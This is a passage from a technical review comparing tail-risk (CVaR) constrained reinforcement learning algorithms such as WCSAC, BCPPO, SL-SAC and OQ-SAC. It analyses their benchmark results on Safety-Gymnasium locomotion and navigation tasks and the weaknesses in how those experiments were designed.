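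*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) addresses the same problem with a method called SDAC. It trains distributional critics on new targets designed for low bias, and combines the gradients of several constraints in one trust-region update. The paper attributes SDAC's stable constraint satisfaction on locomotion tasks to these critics. If that is right, the gain comes from estimating cost more accurately, which would also help an expected-cost constraint.

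*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a CVaR constraint because violations can be frequent even when the average cost is within budget. The best independent test of a CVaR-constrained CPO is Tangri and Calliess's comparison, where the method kept violations rare on PointGoal but lost most of the return.

### A tail of steps instead of episodes

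*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to single steps. An optimised certainty equivalent is a risk measure with the same structure as the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, but with a choice of penalty functions in place of (1/α)(·)⁺. CVaR is the member of this family used in the paper's experiments.

The constraint limits the average cost of the worst share α of steps drawn at random from the agent's experience, with later steps less likely to be drawn because of discounting. Lee and colleagues prefer this version partly because it gives more weight to rare bad events late in an episode. It is also practical because, for fixed values of ν and the safety weight, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, which any standard algorithm can solve. Lee and colleagues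 use PPO and adjust ν and the safety weight between updates.

This version works well for a quantity such as speed, which can take many values. It adds very little when the cost of each step is either 0 or 1. If p is the share of steps spent in a hazard, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(1,\;p/\alpha).$$

Keeping the per-step CVaR at or below a limit c, for any c less than 1, means keeping p, the probability that a step falls in a hazard, at or below αc, which is an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget. Suppose one robot spends 10 steps in a hazard in every 1,000-step episode, while another spends 100 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Ignoring discounting, p is 0.01 for both, so their per-step CVaR is identical at every α. Their CVaR of episode cost at α = 0.1 is 10 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

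In their navigation tests, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.3 and the limit to 0. With that limit, α has no effect because the constraint requires p to be zero for any α. The safety weight can also never fall, because the agent cannot do better than the limit. The method then amounts to an increasing penalty for touching a hazard. They acknowledge that 0-or-1 costs make the problem harder because the penalty becomes sparse.

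The results are for the Point robot at level 1, in episodes of 500 steps. Each figure is the mean of the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Return, PPO | Return, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The agent reached zero cost on all four tasks, which is impressive. It kept more than 60% of its return on Circle and Goal, but only about a tenth on Button. However, the only baseline in these runs is unconstrained PPO, so we can't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of a strict constraint. Lee and colleagues point out that the PPO-based methods in Ji and colleagues' benchmark never reached zero cost, but those methods had a cost budget of 25 and weren't trained to reach zero.

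The tests were also easier than the standard benchmark in one respect, because Lee and colleagues started every episode from the same initial state. They added a little random noise to the agent's actions, but if the hazards also returned to the same places, the agent needed to learn only one safe route. Ten episodes are also too few to establish that violations are rare, since a policy that touched a hazard in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without touching one.

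On the velocity tasks, Lee and colleagues constrained the robots' actual speed, so the fastest 30% of steps had to average no more than the speed limit. After 5 to 18 million training steps, ν had settled near the matching quantile of the speed distribution, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the method enforces its constraint. However, the constraint still allows some steps above the limit, and Safety-Gymnasium counts each of these as a violation.

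### BCPPO and a comparison of seven methods

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of these methods, with seven algorithms on five tasks and five seeds each, or 175 training runs. To address rare costs, its own method limits mean cost with a PID-controlled safety weight and penalizes actions on which several cost critics disagree. It does not use a tail constraint.

BCPPO trains five critics to predict the same expected future cost. They start from different random parameters, and every update leaves out a random fifth of the training samples for each critic. If their predictions for an action differ, the agent may have little experience of it. The method converts the standard deviation σ of the predictions into a penalty with a formula that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900 to price financial options. With the threshold that Hou and colleagues chose, the mean prediction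 cancels out and the penalty is a constant times σ, about 0.002σ with their default settings.

The penalty measures uncertainty about the average cost, not the spread of costs across episodes. Five critics could all estimate an action's expected cost at 10, even if its cost is usually 0 and occasionally 100. The safety weight also multiplies the penalty, so the penalty has no effect when the weight is zero. The weight was positive in only 14% of logged updates on average, and in 0.1% on Ant.

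Hou and colleagues removed part of the critics' training data and found that disagreement between the critics rose in the missing region, but that it had almost no correlation with their prediction errors.

The cost in this comparison is not the benchmark's hazard cost. Hou and colleagues replaced it with

$$c=c_a\lVert a\rVert^2+c_b\,\mathbf{1}\{\lVert o\rVert>15\},$$

where a is the action and o is the agent's observation. The agent pays a small amount for large actions and a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the length of its observation vector exceeds 15. The spikes are meant to create a costly tail. They have no consistent physical meaning, because the observations contain different quantities in different tasks, and a robot could drive through hazards all day without triggering one.

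The comparators include three methods that constrain mean cost: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO. These came from OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Hou and colleagues wrote the other three themselves:

- CPPO finds the episodes in the worst 5% by cost and gives their steps up to 20 times the normal weight in the cost term, subject to a cap. All other episodes get no weight in that term.
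- QR PPO trains a critic with 32 quantiles of future cost, and adds the average of the highest ones to the cost term.
- WCSAC is a reproduction of the Gaussian version, checked against the published equations and code.

Hou and colleagues trained each method for a million steps, then ran each policy for 20 episodes and reported CVaR at α = 0.05. The worst 5% of 20 episodes is one episode, so this CVaR is the highest cost observed. The table gives return, mean cost per step and worst-episode cost per step, averaged over the five seeds, with the limit on mean cost under each task.

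| Method | Goal1 (0.65) | Button1 (0.65) | Push1 (0.65) | Hopper (0.0159) | Ant (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 15.3 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 773 / 0.012 / 0.013 | 1,287 / 0.12 / 0.16 |
| CPPO | 17.1 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 14.2 / 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.13 / 0.28 | 607 / 0.008 / 0.009 | 910 / 0.03 / 0.07 |
| QR PPO | 10.0 / 0.16 / 0.35 | 18.6 / 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 533 / 0.010 / 0.011 | 797 / 0.05 / 0.12 |
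| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 1.46 / 2.01 | 14.8 / 1.00 / 1.35 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 1.33 | 3,498 / 0.089 / 0.099 | 3,943 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| CPO | 25.1 / 1.12 / 1.70 | 20.4 / 1.05 / 1.46 | 0.31 / 0.69 / 1.46 | 2,341 / 0.013 / 0.015 | 4,574 / 0.65 / 0.75 |
| FOCOPS | 16.3 / 2.36 / 3.46 | 10.0 / 1.61 / 2.46 | −0.29 / 2.29 / 6.20 | 3,223 / 0.138 / 0.180 | 3,792 / 0.60 / 0.67 |
| WCSAC | −0.01 / 0.006 / 0.006 | −4.8 / 1.26 / 1.38 | −2.25 / 0.61 / 1.08 | 3,129 / 0.010 / 0.016 | −195 / 3.91 / 4.44 |

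The results in the table divide as clearly by codebase as by whether a method attends to the tail, so they support tail constraints less strongly than they first appear to. On Goal1, CPPO earned 91% of PPO-Lagrangian's return with a worst-episode cost about 97% lower. But on the navigation tasks, the three PPO variants that Hou and colleagues wrote all had an average worst-episode cost below 0.65, and the three OmniSafe methods all had one above 1.3. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded its limit on mean cost, the quantity it is meant to constrain, on Goal1 and Button1.

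An ablation helps separate the two explanations. Hou and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty from BCPPO, which leaves PPO with a constraint on mean cost, implemented in their own codebase. They trained both versions for 500,000 steps with five seeds.

| Version | Button1 | Push1 | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 16.3 / 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.29 / 0.52 | 851 / 0.007 / 0.007 |
| Without the penalty | 15.1 / 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.31 / 0.55 | 534 / 0.009 / 0.009 |

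Without the penalty, worst-episode cost was slightly lower on Button1 and slightly higher on Push1, and on both it was less than half that of OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian after a million steps. A plain mean constraint was therefore enough to produce most of the apparent advantage. Differences in implementation and tuning probably explain this, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retune the methods' controllers for a fair comparison.

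CPPO may also have had too few episodes per update to learn from the tail of the cost distribution. In most of the runs, the methods from Hou and colleagues' codebase collected 1,024 steps per update, about one full navigation episode. Some Button1 and Push1 runs used only 256. Unless the program ranked episodes from several batches together, it could not have distinguished high-cost episodes from low-cost ones on these tasks.

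The main claim for BCPPO is that no other method had both a higher mean return and a lower CVaR on any task. This is true of the averages, but on Goal1 it depends on a difference of 0.27 in return between BCPPO and CPPO, and the standard deviation across seeds was more than 6. CPPO's worst-episode cost on that task was less than a third of BCPPO's. Confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three of the 30 comparisons with another method on a single task, and two of those three were against WCSAC.

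The locomotion tasks were a weak test of tail risk. BCPPO's final policies never triggered a spike on Hopper, so their cost came entirely from the size of their actions and hardly varied between episodes. On Ant, every method except WCSAC had a cost far below the limit of 3.4, so the constraint can't explain why BCPPO earned a third of PPO-Lagrangian's return.

In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy kept its mean cost within the limit but had a worst episode above it. A tail constraint is meant to prevent this outcome, which occurred in only about 10% of runs even though the cost was designed to produce rare spikes. A limit closer to the costs the agents incurred would probably have produced more such cases.

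WCSAC had the most uneven results. On Hopper its return was 3,129 with a mean cost of 0.010. That return was the highest of any method that met the cost limit and four times BCPPO's. On Goal1 it had no return and almost no cost, as would be expected from a robot that hardly moved. On Ant it had the lowest return and the highest cost. Hou and colleagues say they cannot tell from their runs whether the Gaussian cost model, the reuse of stored experience or unsuitable settings caused these failures, and they do not generalise the failures to other conditions.

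## Later comparisons that include worst-case critics

Several groups have since run worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) as a baseline for their own methods. In one 2026 comparison, it had a lower average cost than SAC-Lagrangian on eight of ten tasks, which supports the original finding. In other comparisons, it either kept costs low mainly because the robot did nothing useful or did not keep them low. On some tasks, two groups' versions of WCSAC differ more from each other than WCSAC differs from the methods it is compared with.

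### A safety weight driven by measured costs

Keswani and colleagues started from the quantile version of WCSAC and changed two things. The result is Safe Langevin SAC, or SL-SAC.

The most important change here is to the safety weight. WCSAC raises the weight when its critic predicts a CVaR above the limit. Keswani and colleagues object that this makes safety depend on the critic's accuracy. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low and the agent keeps violating the constraint. This probably happened to Yang and colleagues' Gaussian agents in 2022.

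SL-SAC instead keeps a list W of the total costs of recent training episodes, and adjusts the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-d)\big).$$

Suppose the list holds ten episodes, five with a cost of 10 and five with a cost of 50, and the budget is 25. The mean is 30 and the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 50, so using CVaR raises the weight in proportion to an excess of 25 instead of 5. Both the costs and the budget are undiscounted, which avoids the rough conversion that WCSAC needs. The program repeats this update at every step, but the list changes only when an episode ends. In a 1,000-step task, a CVaR above the budget raises the weight about 1,000 times before the list changes.

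This fixes only part of the problem, because the policy still learns by minimising λ times the critic's predicted CVaR. Doubling λ makes up for a critic that underestimates every cost by half, but a larger λ will not steer the robot away from a route that the critic has not learned is dangerous.

SL-SAC's other change is to train three pairs of reward critics and add random noise to each of their updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise is meant to stop the networks from converging on solutions that generalise poorly. It is not directly related to tail risk, and Keswani and colleagues left it out of the cost critic because it made the quantiles unstable.

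Their ablations vary the noise, the number of critics and α, but none restores WCSAC's weight rule in SL-SAC, so we can't tell how much of SL-SAC's advantage comes from using measured costs. On PointGoal1, with α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming adjusted a safety weight using the measured CVaR of the last ten episodes, and no setting they evaluated had a safe cost tail.

### Ten tasks with a quantile critic

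Keswani and colleagues compared six algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost budget of 25 and five seeds. They evaluated each final policy over 30 episodes. WCSAC, which had a quantile critic, and SL-SAC both used α = 0.5. The other four algorithms constrained mean cost: SAC-Lagrangian, a variant with a PID-controlled weight, and the TD3 versions of both. TD3 is related to SAC but uses a deterministic policy.

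The table gives return and mean episode cost. The last column shows the mean-constrained agent with the highest return among those whose average cost was within budget. Choosing the best of four after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well mean-constrained agents perform.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | SL-SAC | Best mean-constrained agent within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 | 1,823 / 4.6 |
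| HalfCheetah | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,814 / 0.0 | 2,828 / 0.0 | 2,777 / 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 | 2,873 / 23.6 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 | 21.2 / 15.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,142 / 0.3 | 2,995 / 7.2 | 5,184 / 0.0 | 5,428 / 0.2 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 | 935 / 18.6 |
| CarCircle1 | 19.6 / 29.3 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 | 28.4 / 11.3 |
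| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 | 23.9 / 21.5 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 | 69.6 / 4.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 | 16.4 / 17.4 |

The most useful comparison here is between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian, because Keswani and colleagues had no stake in either. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the baselines. Keswani and colleagues chose α and the number of critics for their method, SL-SAC, from their own ablations, some of them on the same tasks. That could favour SL-SAC over WCSAC, but it gives neither baseline an obvious advantage over the other.

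WCSAC kept its average cost within budget on nine tasks and SAC-Lagrangian on six. On Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, WCSAC had both a lower cost and a higher return. On the four navigation tasks, which have hazards or walls, it had a lower cost, but its return was also lower, by 13% on each of the two Car tasks, 49% on PointCircle1 and 64% on PointGoal1. Another group has therefore reproduced the reduction in cost. But WCSAC differed from SAC-Lagrangian in both its quantile critic and its α, and in Yang and colleagues' 2022 results the critic accounted for most of the reduction in mean cost on CarButton1 and PointGoal1.

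Keswani and colleagues report only mean costs, even though two of their six algorithms train on the tail of the cost distribution. But the worst half of episodes can average at most twice the overall mean, so a mean of 12.5 or less guarantees that the CVaR at α = 0.5 is within 25. WCSAC has a mean this low on six tasks, SL-SAC on seven and SAC-Lagrangian on two. At α = 0.1 the guarantee requires a mean of 2.5 or less, which WCSAC achieves only on HalfCheetah.

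They also derive a bound on how often an agent that meets its tail constraint will exceed the budget. If costs beyond the value at risk follow an exponential distribution, the exceedance rate is at most α/e, or about 18% at α = 0.5. Without that assumption, the bound is 50%. They don't report exceedance rates, so readers can't check how well the bound describes these agents.

SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC on HalfCheetah, and it was the only algorithm within budget on all ten. On Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, it also got more reward than any mean-constrained agent that stayed within budget. Its advantage was smallest on the navigation tasks, although their random layouts ought to make accounting for the tail of the cost distribution most useful there. On PointGoal1, TD3 with a PID-controlled weight got 48% more reward than SL-SAC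 at almost the same cost. On PointCircle1, TD3-Lagrangian got 49% more reward at about a fifth of the cost.

The spreads in the table suggest that some of these averages include failed runs. Keswani and colleagues describe the spreads as standard errors across seeds, but they give WCSAC's cost on Hopper as 15.4 ± 38.2, and the standard error of non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean. On CarCircle1 and PointCircle1, WCSAC's spread is 1.41 times its mean. The standard deviation would have that value if a third of the runs had a cost of 47 per episode on CarCircle1 and 32 on PointCircle1, and the others had none. If so, WCSAC went over budget in some runs on both tasks, even though its average costs were 15.8 and 10.7.

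Keswani and colleagues also tested the algorithms in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads and traffic. Colliding or leaving the road had a cost of 1, and the budget was 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC and WCSAC did best, clearly ahead of the Lagrangian and PID baselines, though every algorithm's cost ended above the budget. This is some of the better evidence for tail-based critics because traffic varies, unlike a fixed speed limit.

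### Eight tasks against other kinds of constraint

WCSAC did much worse in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method replaces the cost budget with a discount on reward. Later in training, a violation of size v multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by e^(−0.9v). Later rewards therefore count for 41% of their normal value after one violation of size 1, and 17% after two. AS-SAC is the version of this method built on soft actor-critic.

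Each algorithm trained for a million steps with five seeds and a cost budget of 25. The comparison did not include SAC-Lagrangian, so the closest mean-constrained baseline is MPO-PID, which also learns from stored experience but uses a different base algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. The table gives return and episode cost.

| Task | WCSAC | CPO | MPO-PID | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
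| Ant | −2,301 / 0.1 | 1,522 / 20.0 | 543 / 33.7 | 2,779 / 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,824 / 1.3 | 1,163 / 18.2 | 2,498 / 47.9 | 2,608 / 0.2 |
| Humanoid | 1,153 / 0.4 | 881 / 7.2 | 2,500 / 1.1 | 5,549 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 885 / 0.0 | 1,115 / 18.8 | 1,269 / 76.7 | 681 / 3.5 |
| CarButton | −1.3 / 47.1 | −0.8 / 41.0 | 0.5 / 61.8 | 0.1 / 311 |
| PointGoal | −0.1 / 0.0 | 8.2 / 32.8 | 12.9 / 29.5 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
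| RacecarCircle | 25.8 / 140 | 1.6 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 9.8 | 26.6 / 22.6 |
| PointPush | −1.1 / 46.8 | 0.4 / 18.3 | 2.4 / 30.0 | −0.3 / 80.7 |

WCSAC had a lower cost than MPO-PID on six of the eight tasks, but on four of those six it earned less than half of MPO-PID's return or none. It both kept its cost within budget and earned a clearly positive return on only three tasks, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Hopper. On RacecarCircle, its return was about the same as AS-SAC's, but its cost was six times as high.

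The PointGoal result shows how a summary statistic can hide high-cost runs. WCSAC's cost is 0.0, but its confidence interval extends to 28.1. The figures appear to be interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results. With five seeds, that would exclude the highest-cost run, making the statistic an odd choice for judging an algorithm designed to limit the worst outcomes.

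The settings may explain some of the failures. Milosevic and colleagues took each baseline's settings from its original publication, but Yang and colleagues had tuned WCSAC for navigation, not for the velocity tasks. The listed settings also give WCSAC no bonus for varied actions, although the published algorithm includes one and AS-SAC has an adaptive one. Without the bonus, an agent can stop exploring before it has learned the task. The listed "CVaR confidence level" of 0.9 could mean either α = 0.9 or α = 0.1, and the second adds nine times as many standard deviations to the predicted cost.

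### Measured tails on four velocity tasks

Tetteh and Fleming directly measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. They wrote their own Gaussian version of WCSAC with α = 0.1, trained it for a million steps with three seeds, and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The table compares WCSAC with their runs of SAC-Lagrangian from the OmniSafe library. Each cell gives the return and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, for which the budget is 25.

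| Task | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 |
| Ant | −683 / 4.5 | 2,909 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 481 / 34.3 | 1,273 / 6.8 |
| Hopper | 1,016 / 179.8 | 1,164 / 97 |

WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed in two tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant. The HalfCheetah result is a real success, with a high return and zero cost. The Ant result means little, because the robot failed to walk forward and so couldn't exceed the speed limit, and SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe there with a return of 2,909. On Walker2d and Hopper, the agent trained on tail cost had higher tail costs and a lower return than the agent trained on mean cost.

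These runs test how WCSAC predicts cost more than how it enforces a budget. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the safety weight at 5, so an action that adds 1 to the predicted tail cost is worth taking whenever it adds more than 5 to the predicted return, however far the agent is over budget. With an adjustable weight, the penalty on Hopper should have kept rising. For their own method, they chose a separate weight between 20 and 30 for each velocity task. A weight of 5 may have been too low for Walker2d and Hopper, but that can't have been the only problem, because WCSAC had very low costs and a negative return on Ant with the same weight.

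WCSAC's results on Ant vary widely between research groups. With the same budget, its return was 2,846 for Keswani and colleagues, −683 for Tetteh and Fleming and −2,301 for Milosevic and colleagues. Hou and colleagues' reproduction also had a negative return, though with a different cost signal. Keswani and colleagues' version had a quantile critic, an adjustable weight and α = 0.5. The others differed from it in several of these respects at once, so the cause is unclear. A poor result for WCSAC in a table of baselines is therefore weak evidence against tail constraints in general, and outperforming a badly performing WCSAC is weak evidence for a new method.

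### Two approaches from 2023

In earlier work, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) questioned whether an agent needs to predict the cost distribution. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, they let the agent observe its accumulated cost and subtracted a penalty from its reward once that cost passed the budget. Their method, Safe SAC, chooses actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost stays within the budget. Unlike in WCSAC, the limit on future cost therefore tightens as the agent accumulates cost.

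They proved that the form of the penalty determines which constraint the agent solves. A penalty proportional to the excess over the budget corresponds to a limit b on the average excess, E[(C − d)⁺]. They call this a CVaR constraint, although it has no α. The two are related, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev form implies

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\;\le\; d+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

If the average excess is at most 1, for example, the worst 10% of episodes can average at most 10 above the budget.

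On a simulated highway merge, averaged over five runs, Safe SAC had a slightly higher return and a slightly lower mean cost than WCSAC. Jiang and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly. This is only one task, and mean cost is again a poor measure of the tail, but the result suggests that tracking past cost can provide some of the benefit of a distributional critic.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses violations during training. A dead end is a state from which every possible policy leads to failure, such as a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time. Before the agent starts learning its task, the method uses stored data to train a recovery policy and a critic that predicts whether that policy can still avoid failure. During training, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the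 agent's chosen action as too risky.

The critic evaluates the recovery policy instead of the agent's own policy, so an untrained agent's mistakes do not make a safe state look dangerous. In a deterministic environment where every dead end leads to failure within H steps, the lowest achievable discounted cost is 0 from a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) from a dead end. If the critic is accurate, a threshold between those values separates safe states from dead ends exactly.

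Zhang and colleagues report that their agent performs tasks better and commits fewer violations than existing algorithms. Fewer violations during training are expected, because their agent starts with recorded examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, while WCSAC has to enter hazards to learn their costs. Their episodes also end at the first violation, so the episode cost is always 0 or 1. A tail constraint would therefore amount to a stricter limit on the average cost, as it does for single steps with 0-or-1 costs.

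## Whether the tail can be controlled while the task still gets done

An agent can usually reduce its violations by not doing the task. In several of the comparisons so far, the policy with the lowest cost also had a return near or below zero, so its low cost is weak evidence that it had learned to do the task safely.

Tetteh and Fleming compare policies at held return, meaning policies that earn about the same average reward on the same task. Suppose one navigation policy earns 25 and has an average cost of 110 in its worst tenth of episodes. A policy that earns 24 and lowers that cost to 20 would show that training can control the tail at held return, but one that lowers it to 20 while earning only 2 would not. They set no fixed tolerance for "about the same" because reward scales differ between tasks, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

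### Five standard algorithms in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming first measured the tails of the cost distributions for five algorithms that constrain average cost. They trained each for a million steps with a cost budget of 25, then ran every final policy for 100 episodes on random layouts.

| Task | Algorithm | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR / budget | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
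| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
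| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

None of these algorithms was tail-safe on any task. CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean cost was 19, and the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 of that. The other episodes averaged less than 6. CPO also earned very little reward.

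In the other eight rows, the mean cost is also far above the budget, which is a more basic problem. With SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, even the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs averaged about 40. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, lists a return of 27.2 and a mean cost of 46 for unconstrained TRPO on this task after ten million steps. TRPO-Lagrangian's return of 25.7 and mean cost of 47 after a million steps are almost the same, so the constraint had apparently had very little effect by then.

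Giving up on the task doesn't guarantee a safe tail either. The single SAC-Lagrangian run on PointGoal2 earned no reward and still had the largest tail in the table. A robot that has stopped pursuing goals can come to rest in a hazard, where it incurs a cost on every remaining step.

### Four families of stronger constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget with four kinds of stronger constraint. They made 38 training runs with one seed each, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

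- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether a violation is coming. Its target is the larger of two numbers: 1 if the agent is violating the constraint now, and the discounted prediction for the next step. In some versions, the policy maximises return wherever the critic predicts that the agent can stay safe, and minimises predicted violation everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) lets the agent observe the share of its budget that remains. The share starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 for each unit of cost. Once it is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward.
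- A tail-driven safety weight (12 runs) keeps SAC-Lagrangian's ordinary critic but adjusts the weight using the last ten training episodes. The program uses either their CVaR at α = 0.1 or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile CVaR critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalises actions by the average of the highest ones. The weight again follows the measured CVaR of recent episodes.

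Feasibility gating and budget as state are poorly suited to reducing the size of large violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gating critic's target for a violation 10 steps ahead is about 0.90, whether the robot will then spend one step in the hazard or 300. Deep inside a hazard, every action has a value of 1, so the critic can't identify which actions lead out. With budget as state, if the penalty is the same on every step, an agent that has already exceeded its budget has no incentive to avoid further cost. Both methods can make violations rarer, but the worst tenth of episodes depends heavily on how long violations last. In Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cost over time, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulate violations over long stretches.

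The other two families do respond to the size of violations, but they rely on very little data. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so one bad episode can keep raising the weight until it drops off the list ten episodes later.

All four families failed in the same way. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming ran the full 100-episode test on 16 of the constrained policies, and none was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The weight-based methods kept a high return only when the weight was close to zero, where their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every setting and the CVaR was between 200 and 420.

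Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through to do the task, so no penalty can be selective enough. This could explain the loss of return but not the large tails that remained, because a robot that reaches no goals has no need to cross a hazard. Policies with no return and a CVaR of 130 look more like policies that never learned to avoid or leave hazards.

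### Optimistic exploration and the contrast with locomotion

For their main experiment, Tetteh and Fleming adapted a 2025 method called ORAC, and named their version OQ-SAC. The idea is that a heavily penalised agent may stop exploring before it finds behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC therefore collects data with slightly more optimistic actions than its policy would choose:

1. Three critics predict reward, and three more predict 16 quantiles of future cost. The policy learns from their averages, and its penalty uses the top quarter of the cost quantiles (α = 0.25).
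2. During data collection, the program samples an action from the policy and calculates an optimistic score for it. The score adds two standard deviations of the critics' disagreement to the predicted reward, and subtracts one standard deviation from the predicted tail cost.
3. The program moves the action a small distance in the direction that raises this score, and the robot carries out the adjusted action.

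For example, if the three critics predict rewards of 8, 10 and 12 for an action, its optimistic reward is about 13.3, while an action that all three rate at 11 scores 11. The agent therefore tends to try actions on which its critics disagree, and the results improve the critics' predictions.

The safety weight is fixed for each task, at 20 to 30 in locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation, so the budget of 25 does not affect the training updates. Tetteh and Fleming chose fixed weights after a single run on Ant with an adjustable weight. That run reached a logged return of 2,715 and then ended at −628.

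The experiments compared OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks. Each table cell gives return, mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.1, averaged over three seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
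| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

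OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three of the four locomotion tasks. In the fourth, Walker2d, one of the five seeds narrowly missed being tail-safe, with a CVaR of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

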